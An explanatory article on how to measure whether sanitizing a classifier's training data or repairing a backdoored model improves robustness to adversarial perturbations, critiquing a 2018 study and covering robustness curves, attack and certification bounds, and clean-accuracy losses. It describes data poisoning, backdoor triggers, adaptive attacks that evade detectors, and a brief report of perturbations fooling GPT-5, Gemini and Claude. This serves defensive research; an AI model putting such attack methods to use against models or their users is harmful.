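# How to measure whether a sanitized machine-learning model is more robust to adversarial perturbations

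## What a sanitized model is and what "more robust" means

A sanitized model is one whose developers removed suspect examples from its training data, or repaired it after training to remove behaviour that someone had planted. An unsanitized model was trained on all the data or left unrepaired. Developers sometimes sanitize a model hoping to make it more resistant to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, chosen to make the model misclassify it. To test whether this worked, researchers must measure both models, and the several measures available can disagree. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

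### Three practices with one name

Liu, Chen and Chen (2018), in *Less is More*, use "sanitization" to mean removing outliers from a training set that they assume nobody has tampered with. They do this solely to make the model more resistant to adversarial perturbations. Their outliers are genuine examples that people find hard to classify, such as a carelessly written digit. They suspect that these examples stretch the region of inputs that a model assigns to a class, and that adversarial inputs then fall inside the stretched part.

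In computer security, sanitizing usually means removing poisoned data, which are examples that an attacker slipped into the training set to damage the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes training data sanitization as cleaning the training set of such examples before training starts. One early method drops any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explain that poisoned examples should be detectable because they must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect. However, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poisoned examples that evade common sanitization methods. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. The test emails were unaltered, so this increase measures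 the damage from poisoning but not either model's robustness to adversarial perturbations.

The third practice, model sanitization, starts from a finished model. The usual concern is a backdoor, planted behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. NIST lists pruning (deleting parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning as ways to repair such a model. IBM's patent *Mitigating adversarial effects in machine learning systems* covers a different repair for someone who has a possibly poisoned model and only a little clean data. The method uses the clean data to train a path between two sets of network weights, then picks a point along the path as the "sanitized ML model". Towards the middle of the path, the trigger works much less often, but the model loses some accuracy on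 ordinary inputs.

The same term can mean different things in different sources, which can mislead readers. Liu and colleagues use a footnote to distinguish their sanitization from "data sanitization", which they take to mean altering individual examples, but Koh and colleagues use "data sanitization" to mean removing examples. In the patent, "adversarial accuracy" is the success rate of attacks such as triggers, so lower is better.

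A trigger also differs from an adversarial perturbation. Cinà and colleagues point out that the attacker chooses a trigger before training but computes an adversarial perturbation at test time, against the current model. A repair can therefore disable a trigger completely and leave the model just as easy to fool with a new perturbation, so robustness to perturbations has to be tested separately.

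### How a tiny change can alter the answer

In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted every colour value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a human, but GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, now labelled it a gibbon (caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

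Their explanation starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε × m × n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the total grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01, shifts of 0.007 add up to about 10.5. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and would typically move the total by about 0.03. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against a chosen perturbation no larger than the noise. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

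Recent models still have this weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 97% in using small perturbations to make GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe a picture as something else.

### The size of a change

"Small" needs a rule for measuring size, which mathematicians call a norm. Four are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts how many values changed.
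- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, but researchers treat it as one. If one value changes by 3 and another by 4, the perturbation has size 2 under ℓ0, 7 under ℓ1, 5 under ℓ2 and 4 under ℓ∞.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 of them by 1/255 has a size of about 0.004 under ℓ∞ and about 1.5 under ℓ2. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 has a size of 1 under every norm, so it is the smaller change under ℓ2 but by far the larger under ℓ∞. Robustness under one norm also need not carry over to another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model that withstands dense changes, which are spread over the whole input, may be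 much weaker against sparse ones, which affect a few values.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use under the stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, uses 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for the larger pictures of ImageNet. The field chose these values by convention so that a change within the budget should never alter what the picture shows. If it did, a new answer from the model would not be an error.

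### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues divide these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without a threat model.

An attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Every perturbation that produces the chosen wrong answer also counts as a successful untargeted attack, so the smallest targeted perturbation is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one. A comparison that uses targeted attacks on one model and untargeted attacks on the other therefore does not reliably show which model is more robust.

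An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge of the defence, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if its design leaks. For a sanitized model, this means assuming the attacker has the model and knows the sanitization method.

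Capabilities cover the norm, the budget and anything else the attacker is allowed to change. Norm budgets fit some problems badly. For example, someone disguising malware does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues accept that real attackers differ from norm-bounded ones, but think a model that fails against norm-bounded attackers will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. Withstanding norm-bounded attackers does not imply that a model will withstand realistic ones.

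### From distances to a curve

Once the norm is fixed, each test input x with correct label y has a minimum adversarial perturbation. Write f(x) for the model's answer and ‖δ‖ for the size of a change δ. Then

d*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where x + δ must still be a valid input, for example a picture with no colour value outside the permitted range. If the model gets x wrong to begin with, no change is needed, and d*(x) = 0.

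The robustness curve collects these distances over the whole test set:

R(ε) = the share of test inputs with d*(x) > ε.

At ε = 0 the curve gives clean accuracy, the share of unmodified inputs that the model classifies correctly. At any other ε it gives robust accuracy, the share of inputs that no perturbation within the budget makes the model misclassify. The curve never rises as ε grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes viewing robustness this way but plots the share of errors, so its curves rise.

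Many studies reduce these distances to a single number, and the choice of number can determine which model appears more robust. In an invented example, five test pictures have distances of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 for an unsanitized model, and 0, 0, 2, 5 and 6 for its sanitized replacement.

| Measure | Unsanitized | Sanitized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 60% | 40% |
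| Robust accuracy at ε = 4 | 0% | 40% |
| Median distance | 3 | 2 |
| Mean distance, all pictures | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Mean distance, only pictures classified correctly at first | 2.4 | 4.3 |

The sanitized model does worse on the first two rows and on the median, and better on the rest. Its lead in the last row comes largely from excluding the two pictures it gets wrong without an attack.

Real curves cross as well. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defended models moved by at least five places in the ranking. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. So a claim that a model is "more robust"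 is incomplete without a norm and a budget, unless one curve lies above the other throughout.

### Why attacks flatter a model and proofs undersell it

Computing d*(x) or robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable for large networks. Croce and colleagues note that, for the usual norm-bounded budgets, computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Researchers instead estimate robustness by attacking the model. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attack. A fixed-budget attack searches within a given ε for a change that causes an error, which gives an estimate of one point on the robustness curve. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, which gives an estimated distance for every input and so an estimate of the whole curve.

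Papers often report the results of fixed-budget attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works. The choice of which inputs to count can change which model looks more robust. In the invented example, if initial errors count as successes, an ideal attack at ε = 2 succeeds on 40% of the five pictures for the unsanitized model and 60% for the sanitized one. If only the pictures that each model first classified correctly are counted, the rates are 40% and 33%, and the sanitized model has the lower rate. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly.

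A successful attack proves that an adversarial perturbation exists, because anyone can feed the altered input to the model and see the wrong answer. A failed attack doesn't prove that none exists. The search may have stopped too early, or the attack's code may be faulty. *AttackBench* reports five programming errors in the attacks it examined. The model may also exhibit gradient masking. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how the model's output responds to a slight change in each input value. When gradients are masked, they are flat or misleading, so the attack misses adversarial perturbations that exist nearby. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can often overcome this, and NIST cites work in which researchers used such attacks to circumvent 13 published defences.

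The distance that a minimum-norm attack finds is therefore equal to d*(x) or larger, and accuracy under attack is equal to robust accuracy or higher. Proofs err on the other side. A certification method establishes, for a given input, a radius within which the model's answer cannot change. Inputs that it fails to certify may be perfectly safe, so the certified share is a floor:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

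The certified lower bound can be far below the model's actual robustness, especially when the developers did not train the model for certification. Carlini and colleagues stress that the proof gives no guarantee about inputs other than those certified.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy is a serious problem when comparing two models. Suppose an attack leaves a sanitized model right on 55% of inputs and the unsanitized one right on 45%. Both figures are upper bounds, and the sanitized model may score higher because the attack has more trouble finding its adversarial perturbations, not because it has fewer of them. A proof that the sanitized model is right on at least 46% would show that it is more robust, because the unsanitized model is right on at most 45%. Without such a proof, the reliability of the comparison depends on how good the attack is at finding adversarial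 perturbations for the higher-scoring model.

### A fair comparison

The two models should face the same test inputs and the same attacker, with only the sanitization changed. "The same attacker" means the same norm, budget, goal, knowledge and computing effort. The attacker has to create new altered pictures for each model. If they prepare the pictures on the unsanitized model and show them to both, they have full knowledge of that model but are guessing about the sanitized one, which favours the sanitized model.

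When sanitization removes data, it is harder to hold everything else constant. The architecture and training procedure can stay the same, but the sanitized model learns from fewer examples, which alone may change its behavior. A third model, trained after removing the same number of examples at random, helps separate the effect of which examples were removed from the effect of how many.

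## The 2018 experiment that used accuracy and distortion

Liu and colleagues sanitized two collections of digit pictures by removing genuine but hard examples. They trained new models on what remained and attacked both these and the original models. They compared how many attacked pictures each model still classified correctly and how much an attack had to change a picture to fool it. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) call the first kind of measure error-rate-based and the second radius-based in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how training data affects robustness.

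Liu and colleagues count a model as more robust if it improves on either measure or helps to detect adversarial inputs. Xiong and colleagues count only correct answers under attack, because a system can detect an altered picture without correctly identifying what it shows.

### Two ways to choose the outliers

The first collection, MNIST, has 60,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures of handwritten digits. To find its outliers, Liu and colleagues first trained a model on computer fonts, reasoning that people can easily read a handwritten digit that resembles a printed one. They used 340 fonts from Windows 10, leaving out nine that are hard to read, and drew each digit in three sizes and at seven angles. The model correctly classified 98.7% of unseen font pictures and 88% of the MNIST training pictures.

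They then discarded every training picture for which the font model gave the correct digit a probability below some threshold, a step they call canonical sanitization. A threshold of 0.7 left 51,241 pictures, and the strictest threshold, 0.9999, left 30,618.

Their other method, self sanitization, uses a model trained on the whole training set and needs no fonts. They ran the same pictures through this model and discarded those where it gave the correct digit too low a probability. The thresholds are much closer to 1 than in the font-based method, presumably because a model gives very high probabilities to the correct digits in pictures it was trained on. A threshold of 0.999 left 56,435 pictures, and 0.9999999 left 24,678.

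"Outlier" is a loose term for what these strict thresholds remove. Liu and colleagues define outliers as examples that people find difficult to classify, but the strictest self sanitization threshold removed 59% of MNIST. That threshold would discard a picture even if the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.9999998.

The second collection, SVHN, consists of colour photographs of house numbers. Liu and colleagues cut out the individual digits and discarded any that were less than 10 pixels wide or high, which left 40,556 training pictures and 9,790 test pictures. They used only self sanitization on SVHN, because no reasonable set of model digits could cover its range of colours, angles and lighting.

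### Accuracy under a gradient-sign attack

The first attack computes, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the model's error. It moves every pixel a small step α in that direction, then repeats the process on the altered image. After each step, it limits the changes so that no pixel is more than ε from its original value. Liu and colleagues ran the attack for 5, 10 and 15 steps.

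After five attack steps on MNIST, the unsanitized model classified 53.3% of the pictures correctly. The model trained with the strictest canonical sanitization reached 82.8%, and the one trained with the strictest self sanitization reached slightly more than 92.6%. Accuracy fell with more steps, but models trained with higher thresholds still did better.

These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. They are probably loose, because even the undefended model still classified more than half the pictures correctly after five steps, whereas the study's second attack fooled every model.

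The paper also doesn't report ε, so readers can't place its results on a robustness curve. It doesn't report α either, which makes the effect of adding steps unclear, because n steps can move a pixel by at most n × α. If α were 0.01 and ε were 0.1, for example, five steps could move a pixel by at most 0.05, half of what ε allows. Ten steps would then allow larger changes as well as a longer search.

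Liu and colleagues conclude that sanitization improved accuracy under this attack on both MNIST and SVHN, but they report results for the attack only on MNIST.

### Distortion under the Carlini–Wagner attack

The second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong answer. A confidence setting controls how far that answer's score must exceed the others. At a setting of zero, the average change needed on MNIST was 2.1 for the unsanitized model, 2.55 after the strictest canonical sanitization and 2.63 after the strictest self sanitization. A change of 2.1 is equivalent to shifting each of a picture's 784 pixels by 0.075, and 2.63 is equivalent to a shift of 0.094. Liu and colleagues found that the average also rose with the threshold on SVHN.

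The attack eventually fooled every model, so its success rate could not have distinguished them, but the distances could. The average distance grew by only a quarter, which suggests a more modest gain than the rise in accuracy from 53.3% to 92.6%.

The increase in average distance from 2.1 to 2.63 could mean that every picture became somewhat harder to attack, or that a minority became much harder. Liu and colleagues report no medians or other information about the spread. They also do not state how they chose the wrong answers, or whether they included pictures that the model misclassified before the attack. Each distance is only the smallest that the attack found, so the increase could partly reflect gradient masking.

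### The loss of clean accuracy

On SVHN, clean accuracy fell at every threshold. These are some of the results:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Training pictures left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.26% | 40,556 |
| 0.7 | 93.68% | 39,330 |
| 0.9 | 92.74% | 38,153 |
| 0.99 | 91.30% | 34,408 |
| 0.999 | 89.41% | 28,420 |
| 0.9999 | 85.82% | 21,378 |
| 0.9999999 | 58.14% | 4,081 |

At a threshold of 0.999, the strictest for which Liu and colleagues report SVHN distortions, the error rate had risen from 5.74% to 10.59%.

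Liu and colleagues give two figures for the unsanitized SVHN model's accuracy, 98.62% where they introduce the network and 94.26% elsewhere, and do not explain the difference. The loss at 0.999 is 4.9 percentage points if measured from the lower figure and 9.2 if measured from the higher one.

Liu and colleagues also describe the loss differently in different versions of the paper. In the published conference abstract, they write that outliers give a model "better generalization ability but weaker robustness", where generalization means accuracy on new, ordinary inputs. They don't mention this trade-off in the abstract of a longer manuscript, and in its body they write that sanitized models keep high accuracy when enough training data remains. The SVHN figures fit the published abstract better, since accuracy had already slipped when only 3% of the pictures were removed.

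### Detecting attacks by comparing two models

Liu and colleagues considered detection their more important result. Their method relies on the possibility that an adversarial picture may fool one model but not another. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes earlier detectors of this kind, which look for disagreement among several models. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018) proposes another version, which trains two models independently and feeds their outputs to a third that decides whether the input is an attack.

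Liu and colleagues compare the unsanitized model with the sanitized one. Each model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each digit. They measure how far the lists differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i)),

where P(i) is the probability that the unsanitized model gives to digit i, and Q(i) is the sanitized model's probability for the same digit. Suppose the unsanitized model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99, and both models put the remainder on one other digit. If the sanitized model gives the correct digit 0.98, the divergence is about 0.003, using natural logarithms. If it gives 0.01, the divergence is about 4.5.

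On MNIST, Liu and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.0068, so that 98% of ordinary images fell below it. With a canonical sanitized model, the detector caught between 95.56% and 100% of the images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, depending on the attack's confidence setting. It did much worse against the gradient-sign attack when that attack used few steps.

They also built a combined system in which the sanitized model classifies any image the detector doesn't flag. The system counts as correct on an attacked image if it either flags it or gives the correct digit.

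| Result on attacked pictures | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected | 33.80% | 85.47% | 96.31% |
| Correct answers among those let through | 99.84% | 72.72% | 1.71% |
| System right overall | 99.89% | 96.03% | 94.68% |

The figures in the middle row cover only the pictures that the detector did not flag. The arithmetic confirms this for five steps, since 33.80% plus 99.84% of the remaining 66.20% is 99.89%. For 15 steps, the same calculation gives 96.37%. The printed 94.68% must be an error, because the system cannot be right less often than its detector alone.

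The results depended heavily on attack strength. With five attack steps, the sanitized model correctly classified nearly all the attacked pictures that the detector missed. With 15 steps, the detector missed 369 of every 10,000 attacked pictures, and the model classified only about six of those correctly.

The fall from 99.84% to 1.71% covers only the pictures that the detector let through. Over all attacked pictures, the sanitized model's accuracy at five steps was 82.8%, the figure from the accuracy test. At 15 steps it could have been anywhere from 0.06% to 96.37%, because the table does not show how often the model was right about pictures that the detector rejected. The detector lets a picture through only when the two models nearly agree. Among the pictures it let through, they mostly agreed on the correct digit at five steps and on the same wrong digit at 15.

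Both abstracts report a detection accuracy of 94.67% to 99.89%. The 99.89% figure is the combined system's score at five steps, where the detector itself caught only 33.80% of the attacked pictures.

The combined system correctly classified 94.8% of ordinary MNIST images. Since the detector wrongly rejected 2% of them, the sanitized model's own clean accuracy must lie between 94.8% and 96.8%, compared with 99.3% for the unsanitized model.

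On SVHN, the better threshold for removing training pictures depended on whether the measure was detection or distortion. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.999 increased average distortion but reduced the share of Carlini–Wagner pictures the detector caught, at the zero confidence setting, from 94.67% to 83.22%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in detection to overfitting, because the training set had become too small.

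### An attacker who knows about the detector

Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full access to both models but did not know that anyone was comparing their outputs. They left an informed attacker to future work. Such an attacker would look for a picture that makes both models give the same wrong answer with similar probabilities. The 15-step attack produced some of these pictures, although it was not designed to find them.

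Researchers now expect detectors to be tested against adaptive attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), which presents a newer detector, notes that these attacks have often bypassed detectors that seemed reliable. It tests its own detector against attacks that target both the classifier and the detector at once.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, also gives a theoretical reason for caution. The paper proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Given a suspicious picture, the classifier searches within ε/2 for a picture that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. The search will succeed because the unaltered original lies within that distance. Any accepted picture it finds is within ε of the original, so a detector robust at ε guarantees the right label.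 The search is far too slow to use in practice, but the proof offers a way to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The check requires a perturbation budget, which Liu and colleagues do not give for their detector.

### What the missing controls leave open

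Liu and colleagues trained one unsanitized model for each collection and one sanitized model for each threshold and method. On MNIST, the strictest self sanitization left the fewest pictures and scored best on both measures. They did not train any models on random subsets of the same size as the sanitized sets, so the results cannot show whether the better scores came from removing the outliers or from shrinking the set.

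The smaller training set seems the less likely explanation, because Xiong and colleagues report that training a robust model generally takes more data than training an accurate one. But that evidence comes from other experiments, and this one needed its own control. Both sanitization methods also raised the share of 0s and 6s and lowered the share of 1s and 9s, so a good random control should match the sanitized set in both size and mix of digits.

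The experiment also lacks repeated runs. Training normally starts from random settings, so two models trained on identical data can differ in robustness. The improvement was steady across several thresholds, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but its size is uncertain.

The number of attacked pictures may also have been small. Liu and colleagues do not report it, but their MNIST detection rates for the Carlini–Wagner attack are all multiples of 1/135. This would fit a sample of 15 original pictures, each altered nine times, once towards each wrong digit.

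### Later tests

The closest later test comes from Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), whose *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* cites the 2018 study. They ranked training pictures by the size of the perturbation an attack needed to change a model's answer, and treated those that needed the smallest as outliers. They then trained models on slices of 5,000 consecutive pictures from this ranking and measured the average ℓ∞ distance needed to fool each model. Every slice was the same size, so the amount of data could not explain differences between the models.

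On CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, models trained on typical examples were twice as robust as models trained on outliers, but they were only about as robust as models trained on the full training set. On MNIST, where Liu and colleagues reported most of their results, typical examples and outliers produced no significant difference in robustness. The comparison with the full training set is the closest to the one in the 2018 study, but it is not a replication, because the slices were much smaller than any of Liu and colleagues' MNIST sets and the norm and ranking method were different.

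Unlike the 2018 study, more recent experiments have mostly examined adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that removing hard CIFAR-10 pictures can make adversarially trained models more robust. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) also reports gains in some settings, but reports that removing hard examples inevitably lowers clean accuracy.

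## Accuracy on clean data

Carlini and colleagues list failing to report clean accuracy, which is measured without any attack, among the flaws that can invalidate a whole robustness evaluation. They argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are unlikely and do little harm. Subtracting the sanitized model's clean accuracy from the unsanitized model's gives the accuracy lost to sanitization on ordinary inputs.

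Robustness figures need to be reported with clean accuracy because a model can score well on them by always giving the same answer. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 pictures in each of ten classes, so a model that calls everything a cat has a clean accuracy of 10%. No perturbation can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 10% at every budget, higher than that of an ordinary network that an attack has reduced to 0%. Its average distance to an adversarial example, measured over correctly classified pictures, is infinite.

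McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, build a minimum accuracy into the robustness score. They pick the lowest accuracy at which a model would be worth using, and measure the area under the robustness curve only up to the perturbation budget where accuracy drops below that minimum. Their suggested default for ten classes is 25%, so the all-cats model scores zero. For two classes it is 75%, which can be too lenient when one class dominates. If 95% of the files in a test set are harmless, a malware detector that calls every file harmless clears the minimum with a clean accuracy of 95%. Measuring accuracy separately for each class reveals the failure, because it is 100% for harmless files and 0% for malware.

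### Comparing two models on one test set

A test set is a sample, so the accuracy measured on it differs somewhat from the accuracy over all the inputs the model might meet. For a true accuracy p and n independently drawn test inputs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.95 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points. About 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which is a margin of about ±0.4 points.

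The margin of error for a difference between two models is wider if one treats their results as separate samples. In the 2018 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the mildest sanitization of the house-number pictures lowered clean accuracy from 94.26% to 93.68% on 9,790 test pictures. This loss of 0.58 percentage points is within the margin of about ±0.67, so chance could explain it.

Both models classified the same pictures, so their errors can be compared with a paired test. The standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, since the rest carry no information about which model is better. The unsanitized model made about 562 errors and the sanitized one about 619. Suppose they had 400 of these in common. Then the unsanitized model alone was wrong on 162 pictures, and the sanitized model alone on 219. If the models were equally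 good, each of these 381 pictures would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. With no errors in common, the split would be 562 to 619, and one at least as uneven would occur about 10% of the time. The paired test is therefore most sensitive when the models make mostly the same mistakes, as models trained on nearly the same data tend to. It requires each model's answer to every picture, so researchers should publish these along with the totals.

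Even a decisive paired test compares only two trained networks, and retraining either one would change the result slightly. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained the same network 100 times on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Its accuracy averaged 76.06%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. With that spread, two single runs on identical data would differ by 0.8 points or more about once in 20 comparisons. If each side were instead the average of five runs, the difference exceeded that often would be about 0.35 points. A claim about a sanitization method, rather than one trained model, therefore needs several runs with and without sanitization.

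### Losses on rare examples

Removing outliers may take away the only training examples of some rare kind, and an average over the whole test set can hide the damage. Feldman and Zhang measured how much a model depends on individual examples. They define the memorization score of a training example as

P(the model gets it right after training with it) − P(the model gets it right after training without it).

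A score near 1 means that the model rarely predicts an example's label correctly unless it was trained on that example. The influence of a training example on a test picture is how much training on the example raises the model's chance of classifying the picture correctly. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 models on random samples of 70% of CIFAR-100, then compared the models whose sample contained a given example with those whose sample did not.

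Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training picture raised the chance of a correct answer on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test pictures. For 774 of those test pictures, only one training picture had an effect this large. They then removed the training pictures in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained the network 100 times.

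| Test pictures | Full training set | Influential pictures removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The overall loss of 2.5 points came almost entirely from a loss of 27 points on fewer than a tenth of the test pictures.

The size of that loss is partly due to how Feldman and Zhang chose the pictures. They selected test pictures that depended on the removed examples, and CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. Less than a fifth of the pairs of training and test pictures had an influence above 0.4, and those were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series. Unlike Feldman and Zhang, a sanitizer would not choose training pictures to remove because they were useful.

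In another experiment, closer to sanitization, they removed every training picture with a memorization score above a threshold and compared the drop in accuracy with that from removing the same number at random. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 for a random 32%. The highly memorized pictures were a mixture of unusual but genuine examples and mislabelled ones. Feldman's earlier theoretical work shows that the two can be statistically indistinguishable, in which case no filter that relies on the training data alone can remove the mislabelled examples and keep the useful unusual ones.

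On MNIST, the same search for pairs found only 33 affected test pictures out of 10,000. Handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, so the MNIST results of Liu and colleagues are a poor guide to how much sanitization lowers accuracy on more varied data.

Newer results also show how little a small group of pictures affects average accuracy. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which researchers use as a test set. Among pictures with a single label, 410 show a toy, a drawing or some other imitation of the object. All ten models they tested did worse on these than on single-label pictures overall, by between 1.3 and 9.8 points. The group is so small that even a 9.8-point deficit lowers the average by only about 0.13 points.

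Reporting accuracy for each class partly fills this gap and can also reveal weaknesses under attack. Croce and colleagues found that clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 mostly vary together from class to class, but that the deer class loses far more accuracy than the others under ℓ∞ attacks. Per-class figures are noisy when each class has few test images. The margin of error is about ±1.4 points at 95% accuracy with 1,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, but about ±11 points at 80% accuracy with 50 per class, as in ImageNet.

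Removed examples may also be spread thinly across every class, as carelessly written digits are. To detect a drop in accuracy on such examples, researchers can run the sanitization filter over the test set and report accuracy separately for the inputs it would reject and those it would keep. Both clean and robust accuracy are worth reporting for the rejected inputs, because Lee and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that adding hard training examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

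### Test sets that pass through the same filter

Dropping the rejected test inputs, instead of reporting them separately, understates the accuracy lost to sanitization. If Feldman and Zhang had left the 888 affected pictures out of their test set, the measured drop in accuracy from removing the influential training pictures would have fallen from 2.5 points to about 0.2.

People usually clean a test set because the rejected inputs may have wrong labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested how often this is true by checking the ImageNet validation pictures that classifiers get wrong against the new labels from Volkov and colleagues. All 66 classifiers in one group failed on the same 1,892 pictures. Deleting those pictures would raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 83.1% without improving any of its answers.

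Of these pictures, 61% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. A looser filter is harder to justify. A single ResNet-50, a standard image network, misclassified a quarter of the whole set, and only 28% of those pictures had wrong labels. The other 72% were mostly the model's own errors, which should count against its accuracy.

Guo also ranked the pictures by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the assigned label, a score similar to the one Liu and colleagues used to sanitize their training data. Among the lowest-ranked pictures, with the cut-off set to select the same share of the test set, 58% had wrong labels. The inputs that a sanitization filter rejects can thus include both mislabeled and hard cases, so low accuracy on them means little until people have checked the labels. Keeping the original test set whole for the main comparison, and relabeling the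 rejected part before reporting accuracy on it, avoids this problem.

### Wrong test labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets and showed flagged inputs to five crowdworkers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five endorsed it, which gave label error rates of 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.83% for the ImageNet validation set.

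Correcting the label errors barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it greatly changed their ranking on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a new label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Such images made up 2.9% of the test set. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if such images made up 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 in overall corrected accuracy.

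They suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. The selection of images may also have contributed, because the algorithm flagged ImageNet images using the predictions of a ResNet-50. This may have favoured that network and its relatives, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second. They report a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, but it depends on only 18 images.

If their explanation is right, sanitized models in particular may lose clean accuracy by giving correct answers. Suppose the training and test sets contain the same kind of labelling mistake, and sanitization removes the mislabelled training examples. The sanitized model may then give the true answer where the test label is wrong, which counts as an error.

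Later work raised the ImageNet figure. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a sample that included unflagged images, and estimated that about 20% of the labels had problems, including cases where a second label was equally valid. Volkov and colleagues relabelled every picture, judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, and found that a third of the pictures deserve more than one label. They count an answer as correct if it matches any valid label.

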